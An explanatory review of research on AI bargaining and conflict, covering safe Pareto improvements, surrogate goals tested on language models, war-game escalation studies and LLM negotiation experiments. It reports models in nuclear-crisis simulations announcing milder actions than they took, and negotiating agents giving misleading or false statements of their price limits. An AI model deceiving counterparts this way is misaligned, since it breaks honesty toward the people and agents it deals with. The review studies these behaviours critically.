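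In the game over 100, the players have no such unused move. Every outcome except the clash already uses up the whole prize, and improving only the clash changes the incentives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outsider. The players agree that if both commit, they will give the entire 100 to whoever holds a certain security instead of fighting, and they sell that security in advance. Each still gets 0 from a clash, so neither has a reason to commit more often. A buyer who expects a clash 16% of the time would pay up to 16 for the security. If the players get that price and split it equally, each gains 8 whatever happens, and their average payoff rises from 42 to 50, as much as if they always shared the prize.

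This is like insurance in reverse, since the players receive a fixed sum first and pay out if things go badly. The buyer must be unable to influence the game, because it would profit from provoking a clash. The players also can't make other commitments before the sale, and they shouldn't learn the price until afterwards, in case it changes what they expect of each other. These conditions seem easier to meet in a commercial dispute than in a war.

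Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested how often safe improvements exist, using 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Token games with payments made improvements substantially more frequent and larger than earlier methods did. But payments also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to adopt, because they could be used to shift gains from one player to the other.

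### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, drop the assumption that similar games are played alike. Their players submit programs that can read each other, and each player chooses the program that seems best given its own beliefs about the other. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining program, its default, and works as follows:

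1. If the other program does not renegotiate, it plays its default.
2. If the other program does, it works out what would happen if both played their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise they keep to their defaults.

In DiGiovanni's 2026 example, two AI agents negotiate over the values of a successor. Agent A's program demands a 50% share of those values, while Agent B's demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, both programs make the same demands, but when these clash, both propose that the agents fight for control without the doomsday device. This avoids the worst outcome. The agents could also avoid the fight by agreeing to honour the result of a simulated war.

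A player has no reason to refuse to renegotiate if it is certain that others won't treat it worse for being willing to. But the players may propose different improvements and fail to agree again, which Oesterheld and Conitzer called the selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by letting each player's program specify a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other player's program.

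*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains the solution with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that are dividing a territory worth 100. Suppose that war would leave each of them with −50. The worst efficient deal for either country is to concede the whole territory and get 0. Now suppose each program adds some fallback outcomes to the set it will accept:

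- Aliceland's program accepts any outcome that gives Bobbesia exactly 0 and Aliceland 0 or more.
- Bobbesia's program accepts any outcome that gives Aliceland exactly 0 and Bobbesia 0 or more.

The only outcome on both lists gives each country 0, wasting the territory but avoiding the war. Aliceland loses nothing by making this offer. The fallback never gives Bobbesia more than surrender would, so Bobbesia has no reason to bargain harder to get it.

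DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which every player gets at least what it would get in its least favourite efficient outcome. Their proof assumes that:

- the players know each other's payoffs and choose their programs independently
- each can verify the other's program
- each is certain that the other won't punish it for renegotiating or for adding such fallbacks
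- players who would do equally well with or without the fallbacks include them
- if several outcomes are on both lists, the rule for picking one does not make anyone worse off when the players add outcomes that both like at least as much as the one it would have picked

This guarantee is useful when a fight would be worse than surrender for both sides, as in a nuclear war, but it does little for milder conflicts. In the game over 100, if players can demand the whole prize, surrender is worth 0, the same as a clash, so the guarantee adds nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that, in general, players can't be guaranteed more than this. If Aliceland expects Bobbesia to accept Aliceland's favourite deal as the fallback, Aliceland has no reason to offer Bobbesia anything better than 0.

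In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni reports a flaw in the published program. The program offers the fallback to anyone who uses the same type of program, however aggressively they renegotiate, so an opponent has little to lose by asking for more. Making the offer conditional on the opponent's behaviour appears to fix this, but he had not yet confirmed that formally. He also wants to know whether the result holds when one agent commits first, and unpublished work suggests that the main argument does.

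### Giving an agent something harmless to protect

Surrogate goals are meant to deflect threats. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann coined the name in a 2017 post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain surrogate goals with the example of Bob, a business owner who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose Bob has made his agent care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice then loses nothing by threatening to burn the money instead, because the agent is just as likely to give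 in. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob is unharmed.

The agent has to give in to the new threat exactly as often as it would to the old one, and Alice has to believe that it will. If it gave in less often, she would go back to threatening the business.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can do this. They wrote 101 scenarios, mostly with GPT-4's help, and gave each one an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. They compared four methods:

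- **A prompt** explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model to answer a threat to burn money as it would answer the ordinary threat.
- **Three steps** splits the task into separate conversations. The model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original.
- **Three steps with trained rewriting** adds fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

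The researchers tested models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. They sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to threats to burn money with how often it had originally given in to ordinary threats. They also used 1,216 further scenarios to check whether the models became too likely to stop money from burning when nobody was making a threat.

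| Method | Match with the original response to threats | Typical change when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no step-by-step reasoning | poor | over 10 percentage points |
| Prompt with step-by-step reasoning | poor | a little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | best | about 9 points |
| Three steps | close to best | at most 1–5 points, depending on the model |

The researchers favour the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects. With this method, if the model detects no threat to burn money, it answers as if it had no surrogate goal. The simple prompt lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, which left usable three-step results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

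These results are encouraging, but the task was narrow. The models could only give in or refuse, while a real target might answer a threatened advertising campaign with a campaign of its own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. The experiment also had no live opponent, so it doesn't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and threaten that instead. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to add instructions against this. The models are now several generations old, and newer ones may handle all four methods better.

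### Do surrogate goals invite more threats?

If burning money costs Alice as much as the advertisements would, she has no more reason to make threats than before, but she also has no reason to choose that harmless threat over the harmful one. Bob can give her a reason by making the harmless threat slightly cheaper to carry out, but this can lead to more threats. Suppose a threat works 30% of the time, gains Alice $200 when it works and costs her $100 to carry out when it fails. On average, she loses 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = $10 by making it. If carrying it out costs only $80, she gains $4 on average.

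A threat that costs Alice less to carry out also strengthens her bargaining position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this with the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose carrying out a fully credible threat would cost Bob $1,000 and Alice $100. If Bob pays her a ransom *R* instead, he saves 1,000 − *R* and she is better off by 100 + *R*. The Nash solution maximizes the product of these gains, which gives *R* = $450. If the threat would cost Alice only $60, the ransom rises to $470.

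Bob may still benefit from the surrogate goal. He pays $20 more when they reach a deal but avoids losing $1,000 when they don't, so he gains if negotiations fail more than about 2% of the time. But this assumes that the surrogate goal doesn't bring him more threats and that he knows what each threat would cost Alice. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that neither side usually has such precise knowledge.

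Bob could instead make his agent less likely to give in to the original threat. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that this may backfire if Alice ignores the surrogate goal, since his agent would then be more likely to resist threats that actually hurt him.

### Who has a reason to take part?

A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone better off compared with the same demands under the old rules. It doesn't follow that each agent will want to join. Alice may fear that Bob will bargain harder once he knows that a clash would cost less, which is what happens when players adjust in the game over 100. DiGiovanni suggests that agents will therefore insist on conditions, and he considers two:

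- **Participation independence.** An agent's demands are the same as if the other side had not joined.
- **Foreknowledge independence.** Its demands are the same as if it had known from the start that the other side would not join.

Suppose Alice demands 60 whether or not Bob joins, but would have demanded only 50 if she had known he wouldn't. She meets the first condition, so Bob loses nothing by joining at that point. But she raised her demand because she expected him to join. If he refuses, a real conflict is more likely than if nobody had thought of the scheme. DiGiovanni leaves open which condition agents will need.

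The stricter condition would make timing important. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about the threats its demands provoke, so it has a reason to keep those demands moderate. If Bob sets the demands first and adds the surrogate goal later, he can make reckless demands at no risk to himself. Alice would see this and might refuse to threaten the surrogate goal.

Agents that don't use safe Pareto improvements may also bargain harder against anyone known to use them, without looking closely at how that opponent would respond. The proof for renegotiation programs rules this out by assuming that players are certain nobody punishes renegotiation. That assumption is plausible when agents study each other's programs carefully, but less so when they avoid detailed information for fear of being exploited, as Bob does when he refuses to look at Alice's program.

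DiGiovanni still expects capable AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he isn't certain enough to rely on it. Early decisions by AI systems or their developers could rule these improvements out. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. An exception for this case might let it do so with little added risk.

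The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out such schemes. DiGiovanni reports that, in his group's experience, current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. This evidence is informal and may soon be out of date, but it gives some reason to doubt that models that are good at other tasks will automatically be good at bargaining.

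### A waiting period for commitments

Another way to prevent a clash is to give agents time to withdraw their commitments. In a protocol called Boomerang, agents publish commitments on a shared system that timestamps them. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. An agent that committed later can make its decision depend on the decision of one that committed earlier.

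Suppose Alice commits to driving straight, and a second later Bob, not having seen her commitment, does the same. Bob can use the delay to submit the decision "if Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine". Alice, who committed first, can't make her decision depend on his, so she keeps her commitment and Bob swerves. The decisions stay sealed so that neither driver can pressure the other by announcing one early. Another rule lets the drivers replace a hasty result with a better deal if they find one in time.

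This protocol would solve Schelling's problem of the crossing letters, in which each side commits before receiving the other's letter. It would not stop Bob from driving straight anyway, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Agents could also make binding commitments outside the protocol, so it works only if nearly everyone uses it and distrusts commitments made elsewhere. Since the agent that commits first usually wins, agents would still have a reason to publish their demands as fast as they can.

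## Do language models escalate or hold back in conflict games?

Language models have escalated in some conflict games and held back in others. Models from the same developer can look peaceful in one experiment and aggressive in another. Much depends on which game the researchers set up, and that is not always the game the scenario's story suggests.

In war games that Rivera and co-authors published in 2024, language models acted for invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Later studies build on these games by testing newer models and varying the rules more systematically, which makes it easier to see what leads the models to fight.

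### Attack or wait

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games in which agents repeatedly choose to attack or do nothing. The game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The agents see a ranking of the outcomes instead of numerical payoffs. From best to worst, the outcomes are attacking an agent that does nothing, peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks.

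The payoffs are ranked as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, although Chupilkin calls this a security dilemma. An agent that expects an attack does better by attacking too, whereas in Chicken it would hold back because mutual attack is the worst outcome.

In the basic version, two agents don't know how long the game will last. Other versions add a third agent, tell the agents that there are exactly ten periods, or let them send each other messages. In fact every game stopped after ten periods at most. All the agents in a game ran on the same model, and each model played each version 20 times. These are the shares of games that ended in war:

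| Model | Basic version | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Adding a third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because a single attack is enough to start a war. But the share of agents that attacked at some point also rose, from 49% in the basic version to 62% with three agents.

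Allowing messages reduced the number of wars from 52 to 34 out of 80, but probably not because of what the agents wrote. An agent could read a message only in the period after the other agent sent it, and almost all the wars broke out in the first period: 51 of the 52 without messages, and 33 of the 34 with them. So the agents were more peaceful before they had read anything. The prompt's mention of a way to communicate seems to have been enough.

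All 80 games with a known end led to war, 60 of them in the first period. Chupilkin explains this by the familiar argument that cooperation unravels backwards from a known last round, which also appears in some of the models' responses. But it isn't clear that the argument applies here, because an attack ends the game, whereas a player who defects in the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma keeps collecting payoffs in later rounds. The basic prompt also doesn't say whether payoffs add up over the periods.

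Suppose the payoffs do add up, with 3 for each period of peace, 4 for a successful surprise attack and 1 each for mutual attack. Two agents that keep the peace for nine periods and fight in the tenth get 28 each, while an agent that attacks in the first period gets at most 4. Waiting until the last period to attack is then an equilibrium. The models that attacked immediately were applying a textbook argument that works if only the final outcome counts, but it doesn't fit this game.

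If payoffs accumulate, the basic version is also closer to a Stag Hunt, since a long peace is worth more than a surprise attack and fear is the main reason to strike. GPT-5's explanations fit this. In one game it wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff".

Models that know when a game will end don't always enter into conflict immediately. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Defecting did not end the game, and the two models could exchange messages before every move. The researchers chose this single game as an illustration, so it shows only that a model can wait until the last round to defect.

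### Playing Chicken itself

In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, play single rounds of Chicken against each other, with 300 rounds per pairing. Scores run from 0 for the worst possible result to 100 for the best.

Three of the models belong to the same family, Granite 4.1, and differ mainly in size:

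| Model | Drove straight | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3B (smallest) | never | 87.5 |
| Granite 8B | 96% of rounds | 69.6 |
| Granite 30B (largest) | never | 87.3 |

The two models that always swerved had the highest scores of the ten, and Granite 8B, which almost never swerved, had the lowest, at 69.6. A driver who goes straight gets either the best result or a crash, so that score means Granite 8B crashed in roughly three rounds out of ten. Always swerving did well because enough of the other models drove straight. Against opponents that always swerve, driving straight would have scored higher.

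Mammadli and colleagues also estimate that comparisons between models in such games need about 150 runs to become stable, while about five are often enough for ordinary question-answering tests. By this standard, Chupilkin's 20 games per cell are enough to distinguish Claude Sonnet's 0% from GPT-5's 95%, but too few to detect much smaller differences. GPT-5's rise from 95% to 100% when a third agent joins reflects a difference of one game.

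Xie and colleagues gave 24 games, including Hawk-Dove and Battle of the Sexes, to 11 language models and 50 people. Their Hawk-Dove game has the same prize and cost of fighting as the earlier worked example, but each player bears the full cost when both play Hawk. In the mixed equilibrium, each player therefore plays Hawk half the time instead of two-thirds of the time.

The main results average these two games with four other simple two-player games. The models' average behaviour scores ranged from 81.8 to 93.0, compared with 86.3 for people. Each score combines several measures, so we can't tell from it how often a model played Hawk, or which side gave way when two models wanted to meet at different places.

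### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated nuclear crises between two rival powers, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. Each model also stated an intended action, but could take a different one.

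GPT-5.2's actions were within 50 points of its announcements 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's actions usually matched its announcements when little was at stake. But when it took an action ranked between 200 and 500, the range where nuclear threats begin, it had announced something milder 70% of the time.

Payne treats many of these gaps as attempts at deception. But under the detailed rules, a model saw its opponent's announcement only on the next turn, along with the opponent's actual move. So a false announcement couldn't mislead the opponent about that move, though it could affect the model's reputation. Some gaps were accidents, because the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. In Payne's example of a surprise attack, GPT-5.2 announced and chose limited nuclear strikes, and the program turned them into all-out nuclear war.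 Accidents affected only 5–15% of nuclear-level actions, so they can't explain most of Claude's gaps.

In 95% of the games, at least one side took an action ranked 450 or higher, the level of a first nuclear strike. This figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because the actions at 850 and 950 are threats and preparations rather than strikes. Actions at 450 or higher were also rare within a game, making up at most 11% of about 650 choices. One of Payne's tables shows 28 that left the opponent another turn to respond, and the total would be 70 if both sides had also taken one on the last turn of every game. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice by accident.

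### What deadlines did

Some of the crises had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the others could run for up to 40. The results of games between different models were almost reversed:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, its highest action in a game was typically around 175, which means moving nuclear weapons closer to the front. With a deadline, it was around 900, which is more severe than threatening to destroy cities. In one game, GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon on the final turn after writing that there was "no future turn to recover". Opponents that had learned to predict restraint from it failed to predict such moves.

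Payne concludes that a model that seems safe without time pressure may become dangerous with it. This is plausible, but Payne did not run the same crisis with and without a deadline. The games without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers, while those with one included a crisis in which the briefing said that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and another in which defeat would destroy the country and "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadline and the story can't be fully separated, but thinks the models' behavior changed too consistently across crises for the details of each story to be the cause. However, all four stories with a deadline also raised the stakes, which could explain the consistent change.

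### Why did no model back down?

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of choices. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". One explanation he suggests is that training lets models learn to escalate but not to give in. Another is that the models treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

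The scoring offers a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and the amount depended on the gap between the two actions. A side won outright once it was 5 points ahead; otherwise, the side with more territory at the deadline won. Conceding could therefore only lose territory. The two sides also could not end the game with a compromise, the way a buyer and seller can settle on a price. Fighting wore down both armies, but these losses did not count in deciding the winner.

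Payne notes that one side's gain was the other's loss. In the story, both sides should want to avoid disaster, but the scored game was close to zero-sum, so one would expect players to refuse to concede. The scoring may also explain why threats rarely worked, since stepping down usually meant losing territory. Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent stepped down after only 27% of them.

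The scoring rules gave the models no reason to concede, but did not force them to escalate as far as Claude and Gemini did. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a crisis about alliances, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns, although one side slowly lost territory throughout. If the losing side had cared only about winning, it would have tried something else.

A better test of whether models can back down would let the two sides agree to a ceasefire that gives both a higher score than continued fighting. The game would then be mixed-motive in its scoring as well as its story.

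### Advice without an opponent

Jensen and colleagues asked models for recommendations instead of having them play a game. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios and cast real nuclear-armed states, such as France, Pakistan and North Korea, as the state that must decide. The model chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every question five times, with the options in random order. The total was about 380,000 answers, including those to questions on three other nuclear topics. The study isolates what a model recommends before anyone has responded, though it isn't technically a game because it has no opponent or payoffs.

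The models recommended a nuclear threat in 8–22% of answers and nuclear use in less than 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, at 1.9%, but also chose no escalation most often, at 58%.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. In every one of Payne's games with a deadline, it took an action ranked 450 or higher, while here it recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers. Part of the difference is that Payne's figure counts games rather than individual decisions. If a model had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon at each decision, it would use one in about 20% of games with eleven decisions. That is still far below 100%, so the rest of the difference probably comes from the setting, such as an opponent that is winning or a briefing that urges action.

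Jensen and colleagues tested one such influence by adding sentences to otherwise identical questions. They wrote that the state's survival was at risk and raised a large nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of answers with a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 8.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. This test isolates the influence better than Payne's because the crisis stays the same, and the effect was much smaller.

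Changing the country the models advised mattered more. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

The models often answered the same question differently. All five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single run of a crisis simulation may therefore be weak evidence of what the model would do in another run.

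The list of options also limits what researchers can learn. In a smaller follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the options and write their own answer. Models did this in 14 of 24 answers to questions about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. In Chupilkin's game, a model can either attack or do nothing, so it can propose conditional cooperation only in a non-binding message.

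### Is restraint a trait of the model?

The ranking of models by aggression differs across experiments, which suggests that aggression isn't simply a fixed trait of each model. Claude Sonnet was the most peaceful model in Chupilkin's game, yet Payne calls Claude Sonnet 4 a "calculating hawk". GPT-5 was the most warlike in Chupilkin's game, but GPT-5.2 was so restrained in Payne's games without a deadline that it lost all of those it played against other models. Even within Jensen and colleagues' study, Gemini chose no escalation most often in a crisis but refused to cooperate on 69% of arms-control questions.

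The studies used different versions of these models, which may explain some of the contrast. The incentives also differed. In Chupilkin's game, holding back can preserve a peace that both sides value, while in Payne's it usually loses territory. Claude may have been peaceful in one and aggressive in the other because it pursued the goal it had in each. If so, how a developer or user sets the goal matters at least as much as the choice of model.

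Chupilkin sorted the agents' written reasoning by theme, though the results are weak evidence of why agents attacked. In the basic version, about half of the reasoning was about the benefits of cooperating. But about 84% of the material came from the 28 games without a war, because a peaceful game produced 20 pieces of reasoning and a game with an immediate attack produced only two.

In Payne's games, some of the models' reasoning repeats language from their instructions. Gemini described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, which Payne links to Schelling's idea that seeming irrational can be an advantage. But the briefing for one of the two leaders already called him unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, and Claude wrote about its "unpredictable reputation" when it played that leader. A model's actions can also conflict with its stated reasoning. GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent probably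 took restraint for weakness, but it continued to show restraint. Xie and colleagues point out that a model's explanation may not reflect the computation that produced its choice.

Small differences in wording can matter too. Chupilkin did not try other prompts because there is no well-defined set of possible prompts to sample from. A few neutral rewordings would still be informative, especially since the war rate fell by 22.5 percentage points in the version with messages, and most of that drop came before the agents could read any. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewording a military crisis scenario, or just running it again, changed what models decided. They also cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

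It is also hard to tell how much of the models' behavior is role-play. Nothing real was at stake, and a model playing a Cold War leader may write what such a leader would do in a novel. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently when given the same briefings, so the briefings can't have determined their behavior. This shows that the models differ, but not that any of them would act the same way with real weapons. None of the three conflict studies compares the models with people in the same situation, but Lamparth and co-authors did so in 2024 with a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

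These war rates may not hold for the newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models released since. The effects of changing the game's rules may last longer, because all four of Chupilkin's models, from three developers, fought more often when a third agent joined and fought every time they knew when the game would end, although they started from rates as different as 0% and 95%.

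## Do language-model agents miss deals that would profit both sides?

Payne's crisis games gave the two sides no settlement to agree on. When language-model agents negotiate over a price or a contract, they almost always reach a deal if one is possible, but they lose some of its potential value by taking too long or agreeing on poor terms. In some auctions they also demand so much that profitable trades fall through.

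### How the tests work

In a typical test, a buyer agent and a seller agent each receive a private reservation value, or limit. They exchange offers, and usually messages, for a fixed number of rounds. If they don't agree, both get nothing. The researchers know both limits, so they can tell a missed deal from one that was never possible.

The simplest measure is the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement. Another measure, realised gains, is the two sides' combined gain as a percentage of the most they could have gained together. Some researchers also reduce the value of a deal for each round of negotiation. An agent's own share of the gains measures how well it bargained, but a low share is not a joint loss, because the other side gets the rest.

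A high deal rate can hide large losses. Suppose two agents negotiate ten times. Nine of the deals would each create $10 in gains, and the tenth would create $110. If the agents close the nine small deals and miss the large one, their deal rate is 90%, but they realise only $90 of a possible $200, or 45%. If each deal also takes three rounds, and every round after the first destroys a tenth of the remaining value, they keep about $73, or 36%.

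A low deal rate can also overstate the loss. In the sealed-bid equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, traders miss 44% of worthwhile sales but lose only 16% of the possible gains from trade.

When agents bargain only over the price of one object, a deal at any price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum captures all the gains from trade. If they also choose a quantity or swap several goods, they can reach a deal that benefits both and still miss much of the possible gain.

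### Slow agreement in a supply chain

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high, around 80 units, or low, around 40. The two agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

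In the 2,160 main negotiations, where each model bargained with itself, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. Ignoring delay, they realised 95.4% of the possible gains. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, while rational players would in theory take 1.25.

The prompts stated how much each round of waiting reduced each side's profit, from 10% for a patient agent to 60% for the least patient. In their summary, Liang and Xu report that delay wasted 21–34% of the best possible surplus. Their detailed results show somewhat larger losses of 25% when both sides were patient, 39% when the buyer was very impatient, and 34% overall. About 5 of those 34 percentage points came from poor terms and failed deals rather than from waiting.

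Counting delay changes which models look best:

| Model | Average rounds | Realised gains, ignoring delay | Realised gains, counting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.45 | 98.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.75 | 98.7% | 50.8% |
| Rational players in theory | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

These losses are partly artificial. A round between two agents takes seconds, and the cost of waiting existed only in the prompt. Liang and Xu therefore call this a stress test. In a real company, an extra round might add almost no delay, or it might add a day if a manager has to approve every offer. Still, the agents responded only weakly to a cost they knew about. They took 3.39 rounds when both sides were patient and 2.63 when the buyer lost 60% of its profit with each round.

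Part of the delay came from the sellers' opening offers. In theory, a seller that moves first should make an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer refuses, so that the seller learns the buyer's type from the response. The language-model sellers instead proposed 60.5 units on average, a quantity about halfway between the two levels of demand that suits neither type of buyer.

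Failed negotiations accounted for little of the waste. Excluding losses from delay, the agents fell 4.6 percentage points short of the maximum. Of that gap, 2.9 points came from poor terms in otherwise sound contracts, 1.1 from failed negotiations, and 0.6 from contracts that lost money for one side.

### Do agents lie about their limits, and does it pay?

In standard bargaining models, a side that knows the other's limit while hiding its own can take most of the gains. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found the opposite with five language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

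In one experiment, language-model agents traded cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and named a price at the same time, under the trading rule from Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-bid game. A deal that would profit both sides always existed, and the agents found one in 97.5–100% of trials. When only one side knew the other's limit price, the *uninformed* side got 58–70% of the gains.

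The informed agents were not very honest. A judge model, GPT-5.2, scored them from 0 for outright lies to 4 for openness against their own interest. Their averages were between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The averages don't show how often agents lied, and the measured rate depends on the judge. GPT-5.2 rarely found outright lies, while a second judge, GLM 5.2, found them more often. In one trial, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

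The uninformed agents were somewhat trusting, scoring between 2.2 and 2.7 on a scale where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to believe them. But their opening offers protected them. In about two-thirds of trials, an uninformed agent opened with a price the other side could not accept, compared with 5–7% when both sides had full information. The informed agents made softer opening offers than they did under full information, and conceded more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed agents' ignorance to a commitment, like that of Schelling's bargainer who gains by being unable to receive letters.

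Dishonesty alone gained these agents little and had little effect on whether they reached a deal. However, each model played only against itself, so a tougher opponent might still exploit private information.

### When more information prevents trades

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) found that revealing all private information often hurts, although it should help if private information causes missed deals. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in three kinds of market.

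In their auctions, three buyers and three sellers each name one price at the same time and can't revise it. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair trades if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. In one condition, the agents knew only the ranking of buyers by value and of sellers by cost. In another, they knew every buyer's exact value and every seller's exact cost.

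| Model | Realised gains, rankings only | Realised gains, exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Giving the agents exact values lowered realised gains for nine of the ten models. The auctions still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but the buyer's bid was often below the seller's ask. Suppose an item is worth $80 to a buyer and costs a seller $40. If the buyer bids $50 because the seller could accept it, and the seller asks for $70 because the buyer could pay it, they miss a trade that would have gained them $40 in total.

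With exact values, the auction is close to the Nash demand game, which has many equilibria, so the obstacle is miscoordination rather than private information. The Claude Opus 5.5 agents lost more than a third of the gains even though the traders in each of these auctions all used the same model, which should have made it easier for them to predict each other. Auctions between different models also did worse with exact values, by 5–15 percentage points.

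Knowing exact values had a different effect when two agents haggled over one item. With at most four messages, GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in 70% of negotiations when they knew only that some price would suit both, and in 93% when they knew both price limits. In haggling, one agent can accept the other's price, so the two don't have to guess the same number. But the deals became much less equal. With only two messages, GPT-5.1 sellers who knew both price limits got 97% of the gains if they made the offer and less than 1% if they had to answer one.

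In the third kind of market, two agents swapped goods that they valued differently. Giving agents exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's realised gains from 97.7% to 90.8%, because it helped them find counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total. In markets that gave the second agent more scope for such counteroffers, that agent gained 11 points and the first lost 22. Claude Sonnet 5's realised gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, because it had been missing good swaps when it knew less. When there were ten goods instead of two, exact values helped nearly every model.

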